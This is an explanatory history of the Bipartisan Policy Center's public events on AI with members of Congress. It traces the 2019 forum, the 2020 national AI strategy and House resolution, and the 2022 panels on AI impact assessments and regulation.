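# The Bipartisan Policy Center's public events on AI with members of Congress

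## How BPC builds a public AI event, and the first one in 2019

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works with Democrats and Republicans on policy proposals. Since 2019 it has held public events on artificial intelligence (AI), often featuring a member of Congress from each party. Unlike congressional hearings, these events have speakers chosen by BPC rather than a committee, and nobody submits testimony.

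Four former Senate leaders founded BPC in 2007: the Democrats Tom Daschle and George Mitchell, and the Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole. According to BPC's *Democracy depends on bipartisanship*, the idea grew out of the National Commission on Energy Policy, which from 2002 had found members of both parties willing to work on shared bills. BPC argues that a sharply divided Congress passes little that lasts unless the two sides bargain, and that they can bargain without giving up their beliefs. It does not ask politicians to move to the centre, and in a 2023 letter to a Commerce Department agency, *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability*, it wrote of engaging "proud partisans". On that view, a good event doesn't need two members who already agree.

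### The charity and its advocacy partner

BPC is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so lobbying may not make up a substantial part of its work. The IRS, the federal tax agency, counts it as lobbying when a group contacts legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation, or urges the public to do so. Legislation includes resolutions, even those without the force of law. Educational meetings on public policy don't count as lobbying, so BPC can host members of Congress to discuss AI as often as it likes, but it has to limit any campaign for a particular bill.

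A 501(c)(3) organisation may not support or oppose any candidate for office. According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, it may still run voter education activities, including public forums, if they are non-partisan. House seats are up for election every two years, so many of BPC's guests are candidates or soon will be. The rule doesn't require one speaker from each party, but inviting one from each presumably makes it harder to accuse BPC of favouritism.

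BPC Action, a separate organisation under section 501(c)(4), does the lobbying, and can do so without the limit that applies to a charity. BPC Action's *About Us* describes the group's work as "aggressive advocacy" to get bipartisan policies enacted. The group applauded a House resolution on AI strategy in September 2020 and later urged the continuation of a bipartisan task force on AI (BPC Action, 2024). It reported $550,000 in lobbying expenses for the first three months of 2026 (BPC Action, 2026). That sum covers everything from housing to retirement savings. The filing gives no separate figure for AI, but lists it as a subject of its own and again under health, energy and the workforce. The two organisations share a street address and most of a name, so someone at an event could easily take them for one body.

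### The parts of an event

BPC starts with a pair of members of Congress, and has tended to choose people who already work on AI. The first event, in October 2019, featured Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, and Will Hurd, a Texas Republican who had chaired a House subcommittee on information technology. At a BPC online event in August 2020, Hurd appeared with Robin Kelly of Illinois, who had been the senior Democrat on that subcommittee.

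An opening speaker from government or industry introduces the subject. In 2019 the speaker was a White House official, and in 2020 it was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt then chaired the National Security Commission on AI, a body Congress had created to advise it. A panel of experts discusses more specific questions before or after the members of Congress speak. Foster and Hurd closed the 2019 event, while the 2020 conversation with Hurd and Kelly came before the second panel.

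The questioner usually comes from BPC itself. Mark Walsh, a venture investor and BPC board member, interviewed the opening speaker in 2019, and Jason Grumet, then BPC's president, moderated in 2020. Their questions were friendly. In the transcript in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020), Grumet asks Schmidt which single AI policy he would have Congress enact if he could wave a magic wand, and Schmidt answers that he wants federal research funding doubled within five years. Robinson's *Cotiviti CEO Emad Rizk, M.D., on the future of AI in healthcare* recounts that a panellist in 2019 was also asked how he would use a magic wand on healthcare computer systems. Such questions get a clear statement of what a speaker wants, but they are much less useful for finding out what the speaker would give up for it, which a negotiator from the other party would need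 to know.

Audience questions add some of the pressure that is otherwise missing. People in the room asked theirs directly in 2019, while viewers in 2020 sent theirs through YouTube or Facebook live chat or on Twitter, and Grumet chose which to ask. He told Schmidt he had a bunch and could take about two. BPC streamed both events and kept recordings.

A roundtable is a working session where BPC gathers views from officials, company representatives, academics and advocates, then uses them to write a paper or a proposal. It held a series of roundtables for the national AI strategy it developed with Hurd and Kelly, and four white papers followed. Guests come to a roundtable to influence what BPC writes, whereas at a public event they speak to an audience on the record, which gives politicians a reason both to attend and to be careful.

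### "The Future of AI", October 16, 2019

The first event took place at BPC's headquarters on Wednesday, October 16, 2019. The fullest written summary, *Bipartisan Policy Center Event on the Future of AI* (2019) by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, has the heading "Wednesday, October 15, 2019". SIFMA evidently meant October 16, because the 15th was a Tuesday that year. Cotiviti (2019), the healthcare analytics company whose chief executive sat on the panel, published an announcement on the morning of the event that gave the time as Wednesday, October 16, at 10 a.m., and two trade publications that covered the event also give the 16th.

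The speakers' remarks reflect their time, 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The AI they had in mind detected credit card fraud, scored mortgage applications and helped doctors diagnose illness earlier.

Walsh opened by comparing AI to the arrival of atomic energy, with opportunity and threat to balance. His guest, Lynne Parker, assistant director for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the executive order on American leadership in AI that President Trump had signed in February 2019. She outlined its main parts: research and development across government, universities and industry; federal data sets that AI developers could use; retraining and education; technical standards; protection of civil liberties and privacy, so that the public would trust the technology; and work with other countries on common principles, such as through the OECD, an organisation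 of mostly wealthy democracies. She added that the administration was still working on funding for the agencies and on ways to measure how accurate and robust AI systems are.

Walsh asked Parker about trust and the worry that governments would use AI to monitor citizens. Parker replied that most people do not expect misuse, but that the government has to get some areas right. She wanted officials to look at evidence and judge each use of AI separately. One tool for this was the regulatory sandbox, which lets people try out a new technology under supervision before the ordinary rules apply in full. Parker argued that sandboxes would let agencies test AI safely and improve it as they learned.

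He also asked how the work should be divided between Washington and the states. Parker thought the federal government should act neither too early nor too late, that states needed flexibility, and that the country should avoid a patchwork of different laws. The last two aims are in tension, since a state that uses its flexibility adds to the patchwork, and SIFMA's summary doesn't include a rule from her for deciding where a state's freedom should stop. The question was less pressing when she spoke in 2019, because most of the state and city laws that BPC listed as a patchwork in its 2023 letter came later.

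The panel then brought together Suzette Kent, the federal chief information officer; Emad Rizk, a physician and Cotiviti's chief executive; and John Soroushian, who worked on corporate governance and finance at BPC.

Kent was the most optimistic about jobs. Federal News Network quotes her as saying that "creating fear about that is not the best path forward", and that the government already had more openings in data and computing than it expected to fill. She expected automation mostly to relieve federal workers of dull tasks such as copying entries from one report into another. The openings are decent evidence of demand for people with data skills, but they don't show that the clerk who used to copy the entries will get one of those jobs. MeriTalk's *Federal CIO Kent, Rep. Hurd on AI's Impact on the Workforce* notes that the executive order dealt with training people to use AI and didn't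 address the jobs AI might remove. Soroushian agreed with Kent that the debate was often sensationalised, though he regarded retraining as a serious problem.

Kent was less sure of the public's trust than Parker had been. She said that if she had a magic wand, she would use it to find out how to build the trust that would let agencies make fuller use of the data they hold. Her example was the health department, where staff had used data in a lab setting to improve early diagnosis. Rizk thought the worry was partly misplaced. In the exchange, reported in Health Exec's *Bipartisan Policy Center hosts public event on the future of AI*, he pointed out that organisations already hold patient data in silos and use it for their own purposes. Opening the silos ought to increase trust, he argued, because a doctor could then see a patient's whole history. He asked for systems that can exchange records,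 a single identifier for each patient and an update to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

Rizk's argument works better for doctors than for patients, who may well want their doctor to see everything and an insurer to see less. His company, which sells data analytics to health insurers and helped pay for BPC's AI white papers, also had a stake in the answer. A few months later, he spoke more frankly about the weaknesses of the data in an interview with Gould (2020), in *How AI Use Impacts the Entire Care Team*. He explained that an algorithm can classify someone with no medical claims for two years as healthy when that person went without care or got it somewhere the records don't cover.

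Algorithmic bias, the tendency of a system to treat some groups of people worse than others, came up in nearly every part of the morning, and speakers proposed different ways to address it. Parker wanted to deal with it during research and development, through technical standards. Rizk's solution was better data. Soroushian doubted that programming alone could remove bias and proposed comparing a system's bias with that of humans. By that test, an unfair lending system could still pass if loan officers were worse. In the closing session, Foster said that bias was an old problem that had done incredible harm, and that people needed to think hard about what it means to be fair. Both Parker's standards and Soroushian's comparison would need a definition of fairness to measure bias against.

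Foster's main subject was explainability, whether anyone can say why a system reached its decision. He argued that scientists can accept a neural network they don't understand because they can test its predictions by experiment, while a bank that turns down a mortgage never runs that test. The applicant insists she would have paid and the bank cites its neural network's decision, but since there is no loan, nobody finds out who was right. The bank will notice when it lends to people who default, but not when it refuses people who would have repaid, so this second kind of error can go on indefinitely. The argument came from the committee work Foster was doing at the time.

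He also worried about AI's wider effects on jobs and communities, which he compared to the automobile's, and he expected it to change who holds wealth and how armies fight. He thought start-ups would struggle against companies that already owned large data sets. He expected governing AI to be tough, but he thought the regulatory agencies were "savvy" enough to cope.

Hurd began by saying that American technological and military dominance was no longer guaranteed, and that whichever country led in advanced technology would set the rules for the global economy. He spoke of China building technology to control and oppress its own citizens, and of Russia's progress with military AI. *Reps. Kelly & Hurd Partner with Bipartisan Policy Center*, an account from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), adds that he stressed how centrally other governments were funding and directing their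 research. He wanted much more money for research, a government that adopts AI itself, and fewer "onerous regulations". He also wanted retraining, technology education from the early school years, and simpler legal immigration so that talented people from abroad would come and stay. Taken together, these proposals are not obviously Republican. He backed both the Trump administration's AI initiatives and the OECD's principles.

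Foster and Hurd both raised military uses of AI, and both thought workers would need help, but they differed over which danger came first. Foster worried most about harm to Americans from systems already in use or close to it, above all refused mortgages, while Hurd worried most about the United States losing its leadership to a rival state. One policy can accommodate both concerns until someone has to decide how much explanation to demand of a company that is also expected to outpace China. The programme did not make them address that question. They gave closing remarks and took questions from the audience, and the answers SIFMA records from that session are all Foster's.

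Hurd told the audience that he was working with Kelly on a national AI strategy and expected to release it by the following May.

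## The 2020 national AI strategy: from roundtables to a House resolution

Hurd and Kelly had worked on AI for nearly two years before they teamed up with BPC. In 2018, after a series of hearings in their information technology subcommittee, they published *Rise of the Machines*, a paper urging Congress and the executive branch to show more leadership on AI. By October 2019, when Hurd announced the new project, Democrats controlled the House and he no longer chaired a subcommittee. He had also decided not to run again, so he had until his term ended in January 2021 to get Congress to adopt something.

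### The roundtables

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Announces New AI Initiative* lists four subjects for the project: American leadership in AI research, regulation that promotes fairness and privacy without stifling innovation, a skilled workforce, and norms that protect national and economic security. ASME quotes Kelly as saying the country was "woefully underprepared for this technological revolution".

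BPC held about half a dozen meetings over the following months. Grumet later said that more than 80 organisations and individuals had contributed. BPC's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* names most of them and notes that they did not necessarily endorse the results. Google, IBM and Palantir sent people, as did the Department of Energy and the Pentagon's AI centre. So did groups that often criticise the technology industry, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the AI Now Institute and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The list includes nobody from a trade union, which is odd because the project's first paper was about workers.

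Nine companies paid for the papers, and employees of seven of them are on the list. That is relevant to the recommendations on regulation, though the civil rights groups were in the meetings too. More surprisingly, apart from Hurd and his aide, every member of Congress and every congressional aide BPC thanks was a Democrat or worked for one. A BPC spokesman told the National Journal, for *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020), that White House officials had joined parts of the process, so the Trump administration had some say. The drafting still seems to have depended heavily on Hurd for input from Republicans in Congress.

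### Four white papers

The first paper missed Hurd's May target. It came out on July 23, during the pandemic, and three more followed within about five weeks.

Hurd said he and Kelly put the workforce paper first because AI would affect every industry. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and the Workforce* (2020) treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. Its main example is the cash machine, which took over much of a bank teller's work but led banks to employ more tellers, because the tellers now had time for customers. BPC was less optimistic about jobs overall, citing a Brookings Institution estimate that about a quarter of American jobs, some 36 million, would be highly exposed to automation by 2030.

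The paper has 25 recommendations. One was to widen Pell Grants, the federal grants that help students from poorer families pay for college, to cover good job training programmes. Another was for Congress to create Lifelong Learning Accounts, which work much like a workplace retirement plan. Employees pay in, employers match the money up to a limit, and employees spend it on training. BPC admitted that states and cities had tried these accounts but stalled when budgets ran short. The design also leaves out workers who can't afford to pay in, because they get no match, and low-paid workers doing routine tasks are among those most likely to need retraining.

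BPC wrote the national security paper with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The two organizations wanted narrow but strictly enforced export and investment controls to keep sensitive AI technology from China. They also wanted the United States to cooperate with China and Russia on selected problems, because military competition could lead each side to rush poorly understood systems into use and cause an accident or unintended escalation.

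BPC worked with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, on the research paper *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*. Its main proposal was $25 billion a year in federal spending on AI research by 2025. Axios reported in *U.S. should boost AI spending to compete with China, paper argues* that Congress was unlikely to act before Hurd retired. Hurd told Axios that the aim was a structure future Congresses could use.

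The Bipartisan Policy Center's last paper, *AI and Ethics*, came out on the day of the launch event. It proposed building on existing regulation, matching the strictness of the rules to the risk of each use, and encouraging voluntary standards for fairness. It also backed a federal privacy law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reported the recommendations in *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020). EPIC also wanted a privacy law, but it favoured mandatory baseline standards over voluntary ones.

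That difference also came up throughout the roundtables. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments* describes the impact assessment, a structured review of how an AI system may affect people, as the most contentious issue of 2020. The experts couldn't agree on what form an assessment should take or how it should deal with bias. The resolution the House later adopted does not mention impact assessments.

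### The launch on August 25, 2020

BPC presented the strategy online. Schmidt spoke first, followed by Hurd and Kelly, and then a panel of experts. This account follows BPC's transcript.

Schmidt based his case on China's rise. The Soviet Union's economy had been about a third the size of America's, he said, while China was on track to overtake the United States in many respects and was also a major partner. He expected China to end up with a bigger economy, more and better research, wider use of technology and stronger computing infrastructure. "How is that okay?" he asked. He called the Chinese model "high-tech authoritarianism" and said that democracies had not yet offered a convincing alternative. He thought there was still time, but that if a country waited ten or twenty years, its people would wonder how they had missed the danger.

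He argued that the United States should try to advance faster than its competitors, because blocking a competitor may feel good for a while but the competitor usually survives. In his view, America wins when its companies build platforms that the whole world uses, and those companies depend on basic research that only the government will pay for. By his figures, federal research spending had fallen from a peak of 2% or more of GDP to about 0.7%, a level last seen before Sputnik. He therefore wanted Congress to double research funding within five years without taking the money from other programmes.

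The part of this argument about research is stronger than the part about platforms. Schmidt said he was speaking only as chairman of the National Security Commission on AI, but he had run Google, which owns several such platforms, and he didn't explain why what is good for them is good for everyone else. His doubts about blocking are also hard to reconcile with the export controls in the national security paper, which he was there to recommend, and nobody asked him about this.

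Schmidt was more cautious about weapons. He described American doctrine as "human in the loop", which he took to mean that a person makes the final decision. He asked his audience to picture that person with a missile on the way and an AI system telling them to press the button. Hardly anyone, he suggested, would stop to debate the system's accuracy. If he is right, human approval may be a formality in the cases where it matters most. He said the problem would take a lot of work.

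Grumet asked Kelly about the workforce. She said that employers in the Chicago area had about 20,000 openings they couldn't fill for lack of qualified people, even though the pandemic had put millions out of work. She supported training, but wanted to begin with children and with getting people interested in a technology that many feared. Her district has urban, suburban and rural parts, and she said that 40% of people in the rural part could not get online. They would need broadband before they could take an online retraining course.

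She also wanted Congress to educate its own members. AI had not been a high priority for her before she became the subcommittee's senior Democrat. She said Hurd had the 30,000-foot view, while she had the 2,000-foot view of an ordinary person who hadn't realised how much AI was already part of her life.

On discrimination, Hurd said he had learned from Kelly that the country already has laws and should enforce them. A bank employee may not discriminate when deciding on a home loan, so an algorithm may not either, whether the fault lies in the software or in the person using it. This is a useful answer to anyone who thinks existing laws don't cover AI. But those laws are hard to enforce if, as Foster had pointed out in 2019, nobody finds out when a bank wrongly refuses a loan.

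A viewer asked how anyone would know that AI was not reinforcing racism in mortgages, bail and prosecutions. Kelly called for research into bias, shared definitions, transparency and more diverse staff. Hurd replied that the Department of Housing and Urban Development has to understand AI well enough to recognise discrimination, and that the committees overseeing the department have to understand it too. Enforcement therefore depends on hiring people who understand AI, which the government struggles to do. Kelly conceded that the government would never match private salaries, and suggested that companies lend it some of their best people for a couple of years. Hurd spoke of a "cyber national guard" whose members would move between government and industry, or work for the government for perhaps six weeks a year.

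Hurd came closest to a dispute with the other party when he said that breaking up great American companies was no way to compete with China. Earlier, when Grumet described Kelly as an occasional critic of big technology firms, Kelly replied that she wanted them to behave ethically and employ a wider range of people, and the conversation moved on.

Earlier in the conversation, Grumet had asked what a congressional resolution was for. Hurd said that so many committees have jurisdiction over AI that a bill would have to get through several of them, and each would want to fight over it. He said a resolution could set a broad direction, and members could later turn individual recommendations into bills. He urged congressional staff who were watching to sign up their bosses as co-sponsors. Grumet replied, "We are a 501 C3 organization, but I thank you for that opportunity." As a charity, BPC could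 not freely join in the appeal.

### The expert panel

Chandler Morse moderated the second panel. He ran the Washington office of Workday, a software company that helped fund the project. The panelists were Helen Toner of CSET, Martijn Rasser of CNAS and Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist who directed the Brookings Institution's technology centre.

Toner explained that trust matters in military AI because the most advanced systems of the time were fragile and could not explain their decisions, so operators needed to learn when to rely on them. She also argued for working with allies. The United States' share of the world's research spending had fallen from almost 70% in 1960 to less than 30% by about 2018, but the country and a fairly small number of close allies together still accounted for more than half. She cited nuclear weapons as a precedent for cooperating with rivals. Washington and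 Moscow set up direct lines between their leaders, and the United States gave the Soviets a technology for preventing accidental use because both sides were safer if both had it.

Rasser defended the $25 billion, saying that it sounds like a lot but came to about 19% of research spending in fiscal year 2019. He also proposed exchanges of researchers with allied countries and international prize competitions, for example for algorithms that need less data and energy.

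Turner Lee asked whose principles should decide what counts as fair. She did not want the government to regulate film recommendations, but she thought federal guidance might be necessary for AI used in credit, employment and health care. She said some facial recognition systems could not identify her because of her skin colour or when she changed her hair. She was going to keep being Black and changing her hair, she said, so she wanted either better research or a clear notice of what the systems could not do. She added that all of this becomes much harder without a federal privacy law.

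A viewer asked where the research money would come from in a recession. Turner Lee thought that the companies making AI products should pay for much of it, leaving the government to spend on enforcing the law against discrimination. Rasser accepted that there would be trade-offs, though neither he nor Turner Lee named anything to cut or tax. He called the spending an investment in the economy 20 or 30 years ahead, and said the internet, GPS and the transistor came from money the country spent in the 1960s and 1970s. The internet and GPS support his argument, but the transistor is a poor example because Bell Labs, a private laboratory, invented it in 1947.

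### From both chambers to one

Hurd introduced the concurrent resolution, H. Con. Res. 116, on September 16, 2020. According to FedScoop's *Hurd, Kelly make final push to create a national AI strategy*, the resolution contained 78 actions based on BPC's four papers, and three Democrats and three Republicans joined Hurd and Kelly at the start. ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.116* (2020) lists 14 eventual co-sponsors, eight of them Democrats. A week after the introduction, Hurd said at an event that he was still "twisting arms" for more, according to FedScoop's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020).

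Hurd had chosen a resolution to avoid committee disputes, but the House referred it to six committees, including Science, Education and Labor, and Ways and Means. None acted on it. The Senate would also have had to adopt the same text, because a concurrent resolution states the view of both chambers.

On December 4, with a month of the Congress left, Hurd introduced a new version as H. Res. 1250, a simple resolution, which states the view of the House alone and doesn't need the Senate's approval. It went to the same six committees. Four days later Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to take it from the committees and consider it at once. Nobody objected (Congressional Record, 2020), and the House adopted it the same day.

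Neither kind of resolution has the force of law, so all Hurd and Kelly gave up in the switch was the ability to say that Congress as a whole had endorsed the strategy. In its comments on AI risk, BPC later mistakenly told a federal standards agency that the strategy had passed the House as a "concurrent resolution".

Adoption without objection is also limited evidence of support. It shows that no member present cared enough to block the resolution, but without a recorded vote, it doesn't show how many members agreed with the text or had read it. The co-sponsors are better evidence. ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* (2020) lists eight, four from each party, including Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the Science Committee, and Elise Stefanik of New York. In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), Kelly told the House that the resolution grew out of the 2018 hearings and more than a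 year's work with BPC.

The wording had softened between the early draft and the final text. The draft, a concurrent resolution dated September 3, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of Congress* (2020), and the final text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2020). The draft proposed a pilot programme to let people use Pell Grants for job training, fellowships to bring AI experts into government, and committee studies on modernising education. The final version omits all three. The draft also called on committees to "enact" federal privacy legislation, while the final version uses "advance" and "reforms" instead. FedScoop's report in September still mentioned enacting privacy legislation, so that change probably came after the resolution's introduction. Many of the cuts concern education and training, and the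 Education and Labor Committee may have asked for them, but this is a guess.

Some of BPC's most concrete ideas had been dropped even earlier. Lifelong Learning Accounts appear in neither text, and the $25 billion became a wish for the government to "increase investments". The House did add a few requests to the draft, including one for federal agencies to develop policies for identifying the data used to train their AI systems. Overall, though, the text came to ask for less, which made it easier to accept.

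### What became law

Several of the recommendations became law, mostly through legislation that had little to do with the resolution. In March 2020, four months before BPC's first paper, Lucas and the Democratic chair of the Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson, introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). Congress included a version of it in the annual defence bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto.

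That law required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, much like the one BPC had wanted. It also set up a task force to study a national computing and data resource for researchers, which the House had asked Congress to consider in H. Res. 1250. Morse had mentioned at the August event that the framework was already in the defence bill the House had passed that July. This timing makes it hard to treat the law as a result of BPC's papers, but BPC's roundtables had been running for months by then, so some influence can't be ruled out. In its 2023 letter on AI accountability, BPC claimed only that the resolution had incorporated several of its recommendations.

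The proposal to widen Pell Grants, which had dropped out of the bipartisan resolution, took longer to become law. Congress extended the grants to short job training programmes in the tax and spending law of July 2025, which Republicans passed without any Democratic votes. Neither of the two Congresses that followed the resolution passed a general privacy law.

Federal research money fell far short of what Schmidt and Rasser wanted. The National Security Commission on AI proposed in 2021 that non-defence spending on AI research reach $16 billion by fiscal year 2025. The actual figure for that year was about $3.3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That figure excludes defence research, so it isn't strictly comparable with Rasser's $25 billion. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. This doesn't disprove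 Schmidt's warning that companies would not make up for missing federal research money, because the total doesn't show how much went to the basic research he had in mind.

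## Events since 2021: impact assessments, jobs and AI regulation

Experts at BPC's roundtables had disagreed about impact assessments more than any other subject, so in 2022 BPC held a series of four panels on the subject with academics, former officials, companies and civil society groups. BPC listed no sitting member of Congress for any of the panels, and no BPC AI event with a member has been found for 2021 either. Hurd had left the House by June 2023, when Kelly returned to BPC with a different Republican.

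### What an impact assessment asks

An organisation starts an impact assessment before it uses an AI system and continues it while the system is in use. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* summarises the assessment as asking what the system is intended to do and "for whom could it fail?" The organisation also records its choices, such as why it chose one set of training data over another.

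In its summary of the four panels, the Bipartisan Policy Center argues that an impact assessment should be a continuing process rather than a single document. It gives the example of a woman who discovers that a company issuing a new credit card gave her husband a higher limit. If the company has kept track of its decisions, it can look for the one that caused the difference. Otherwise, it can do little more than say that the computer decided, like the bank in Foster's mortgage example.

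Another of BPC's examples shows why testing a system's accuracy is not enough. A health company wants to give extra care to the patients most likely to end up in the emergency room, and it uses health spending as a stand-in for health needs. The system might predict spending very well and still miss people of colour, who may spend less than other patients at the same level of risk. An impact assessment should catch this because it covers whom the system fails as well as how often it is right.

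Canada's government scores impact assessments using a questionnaire with 48 questions about a project's risks and 33 about what officials are doing to reduce them. The combined score determines how much oversight the project needs. Scoring makes projects easy to compare, but someone has to decide how many points a threat to fairness is worth, and BPC concedes that harms to fairness, privacy and dignity are hard to measure.

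An organisation can do all this itself. In a third-party audit, outsiders may examine the reasons for using AI, the system's source code or the effects of its outputs. BPC warned that forcing companies to show auditors their code could conflict with intellectual property law. Some companies have tried a compromise in which an outside law firm helps design the internal review but never receives the code or data.

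### Four panels in 2022

BPC began with definitions. Its *Research and Academic Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessments* reports that experts often disagreed about what the basic terms meant, and that BPC had counted more than 70 frameworks for AI risks and impacts worldwide.

The first panel brought together three computer scientists: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Daniela Rus of MIT and Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Event Recap- Research and Academic Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessments* includes video clips that BPC uploaded in March 2022. BPC asked the panelists how policy could catch up with research and whether AI needed new policies. Its written summary doesn't attribute views to individual panelists. The academics emphasized safeguards for fairness, privacy and civil rights more than the other groups did. They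 also thought that computing power and data had become too concentrated in private companies, and wanted more investment in academic research. They had a stake in this, but their complaint was in line with the House's request that Congress consider a national computing resource for researchers.

The second panel featured two former federal chief technology officers, Aneesh Chopra from the Obama administration and Michael Kratsios from the first Trump administration. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Event Recap- Government Perspectives on AI Impact Assessments*, Chopra called for a way to hold systems accountable and ensure they work as intended. He thought the bar was probably higher when the government runs the system. That seems right, since someone who distrusts a bank can try another but can't choose a different benefits agency. Kratsios wanted more ways for technologists to spend time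 in government, much as Hurd and Kelly had in 2020. He returned to government in 2025 as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Matthew Gaston, who ran the AI division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told the same panel that algorithms are not biased in themselves. He attributed bias to how people use them and perhaps to the data. The health care example doesn't quite fit this view, because the company mistakenly designed the system to predict spending when it cared about illness. That problem existed before any doctor used the system.

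By September 2022, the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) had held a panel for industry alone. *Defining AI Impact Assessments; Industry Perspectives* lists speakers from Google, IBM, Amazon Web Services and BSA, a trade association for software companies. BPC asked them about third-party audits, the government's role and whether each industry needed its own kind of assessment. According to BPC's summary, the panel wanted regulators and developers to work through questions such as auditing and certification before anyone issued binding rules. The panel also said that there is no single ethical framework and that different frameworks lead to different conclusions. That is true, but it could justify delaying rules indefinitely, since philosophers are not expected to agree on one framework.

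### Should the law require an assessment?

The civil society panel on July 12, 2022, addressed this question most directly. Its speakers were Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that trains executives in responsible AI. Thierer posted his talking points the next day in the Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video on Algorithmic Auditing and AI Impact Assessments* (2022), but they cover only his side of the discussion.

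Thierer supported assessments as long as they were voluntary. Companies already audit their finances and safety practices, he argued, and more of them would audit their AI because audits help them avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. He wanted a profession to develop around this work, as one had around privacy, where an international association trains and certifies specialists. The Federal Trade Commission and state authorities could still take action against companies that violated ethical norms.

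He opposed making assessments a formal regulatory process and criticized the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill that would have required developers to carry out assessments and file them with the Federal Trade Commission. He argued that an auditor can check whether the figures in a ledger add up but cannot calculate the correct amount of privacy or safety. Officials would have to decide, and he expected politicians to interfere. Both parties already accused technology companies of manipulating algorithms to censor them, so whichever party was in power could define "safety" or "non-discrimination" to suit itself. Supporters of a mandate in either party should be worried by this, because their opponents will eventually run the agency that enforces it.

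Thierer based his main warning on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. By his figures, early impact statements were sometimes under 10 pages long, while today's average more than 600 pages, plus appendices of over 1,000 pages. They take four and a half years on average, and four of those finished between 2010 and 2017 took at least 17 years. An AI system could be obsolete long before such a review was finished. He also expected developers to move to countries with lighter rules.

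These figures are a good reason to write any mandate carefully, but they are weaker evidence about AI assessments than Thierer suggested. Environmental reviews take so long partly because a project has to wait for them. A law could require a bank to file an assessment without making it wait for an agency's approval. The law could also apply only to decisions such as loans and hiring, since BPC wanted much lighter scrutiny for film recommendations.

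Leaving assessments voluntary doesn't solve the problem of definitions either. A company that assesses its own system still has to decide what counts as harm, and it has an obvious interest in defining it narrowly. The companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. A requirement would at least reach them, though a company could comply by filling in the form and ignoring the result. BPC acknowledged a similar problem, noting that an ethics board might apply an assessment rigorously while the business unit ignored it.

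BPC concluded that its panellists preferred the approach of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was testing a voluntary framework before anyone considered binding rules. The choice of speakers probably partly explains this preference. The civil society panel consisted of an opponent of mandates and the head of a group that works with executives. The speakers BPC listed did not include the American Civil Liberties Union or the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had taken part in the 2020 roundtables. According to BPC, the civil society speakers thought assessments should help people inside a company catch problems rather than expose it to additional liability. Someone harmed by a faulty system might need that liability to get compensation.

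### Europe and the NIST framework

BPC followed the series with an event on September 14, 2022, about whether the European Union (EU) could set AI policy for the United States. The EU was then working on its AI Act, a law with binding rules. BPC's *Could the EU Set U.S. AI Policy and Standards* lists Elham Tabassi of NIST as the guest for the opening conversation, followed by a panel with AI governance researcher Markus Anderljung and BPC staff members John Soroushian and Sabine Neschke.

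The event's main subject was the "Brussels effect". A company that sells in both Europe and the United States may find it cheaper to follow the stricter European rules everywhere than to build two versions of a product. BPC's example was the notice asking permission to use cookies, which many American websites show because of European privacy law. If AI followed the same pattern, American companies might carry out something similar to impact assessments even if Congress didn't require them. BPC put the speakers' answers on video. BPC's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Across the Atlantic* summarises a report it published before the event, which found general agreement that rules should depend on risk, but disagreement over which systems count as risky.

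Later that month, BPC's comments to NIST drew on what it had heard. In *Bipartisan Policy Center Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, Pesner, Neschke and Soroushian argued that everyone can agree on words such as "safe" and "fair" without knowing when a system has met them. They asked NIST to put specific questions from existing assessments, including Canada's, into the framework. They also wanted the framework to specify who is responsible when something goes wrong, and wrote that developers should know they would face consequences for failing to meet clear standards. NIST could not impose such consequences through a voluntary framework.

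### Kelly and Obernolte, June 2023

Kelly joined a new partner, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, for a fireside chat at "Emerging Technology and the Workforce" on June 8. BPC's pages omit the year, but it was almost certainly 2023. The invitation mentions generative AI tools that summarise documents, which few people used before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and June 8 fell on a weekend in 2024 and 2025.

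The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Event Recap* lists three questions BPC asked the two members: how to get government agencies to coordinate on AI, which regulatory model they favoured, and how the whole country could share in the productivity gains. BPC published their answers only on video.

The question about a regulatory model was harder than the magic-wand questions of earlier years because it required a choice. If every agency regulates AI in its own field, the housing department can use what it knows about mortgages, but another agency may define bias differently. A single AI regulator could apply one definition everywhere but would have to learn about mortgages from scratch. In its summary of the 2022 panels, BPC had leaned towards rules for each industry or agency, an approach that makes coordination more important.

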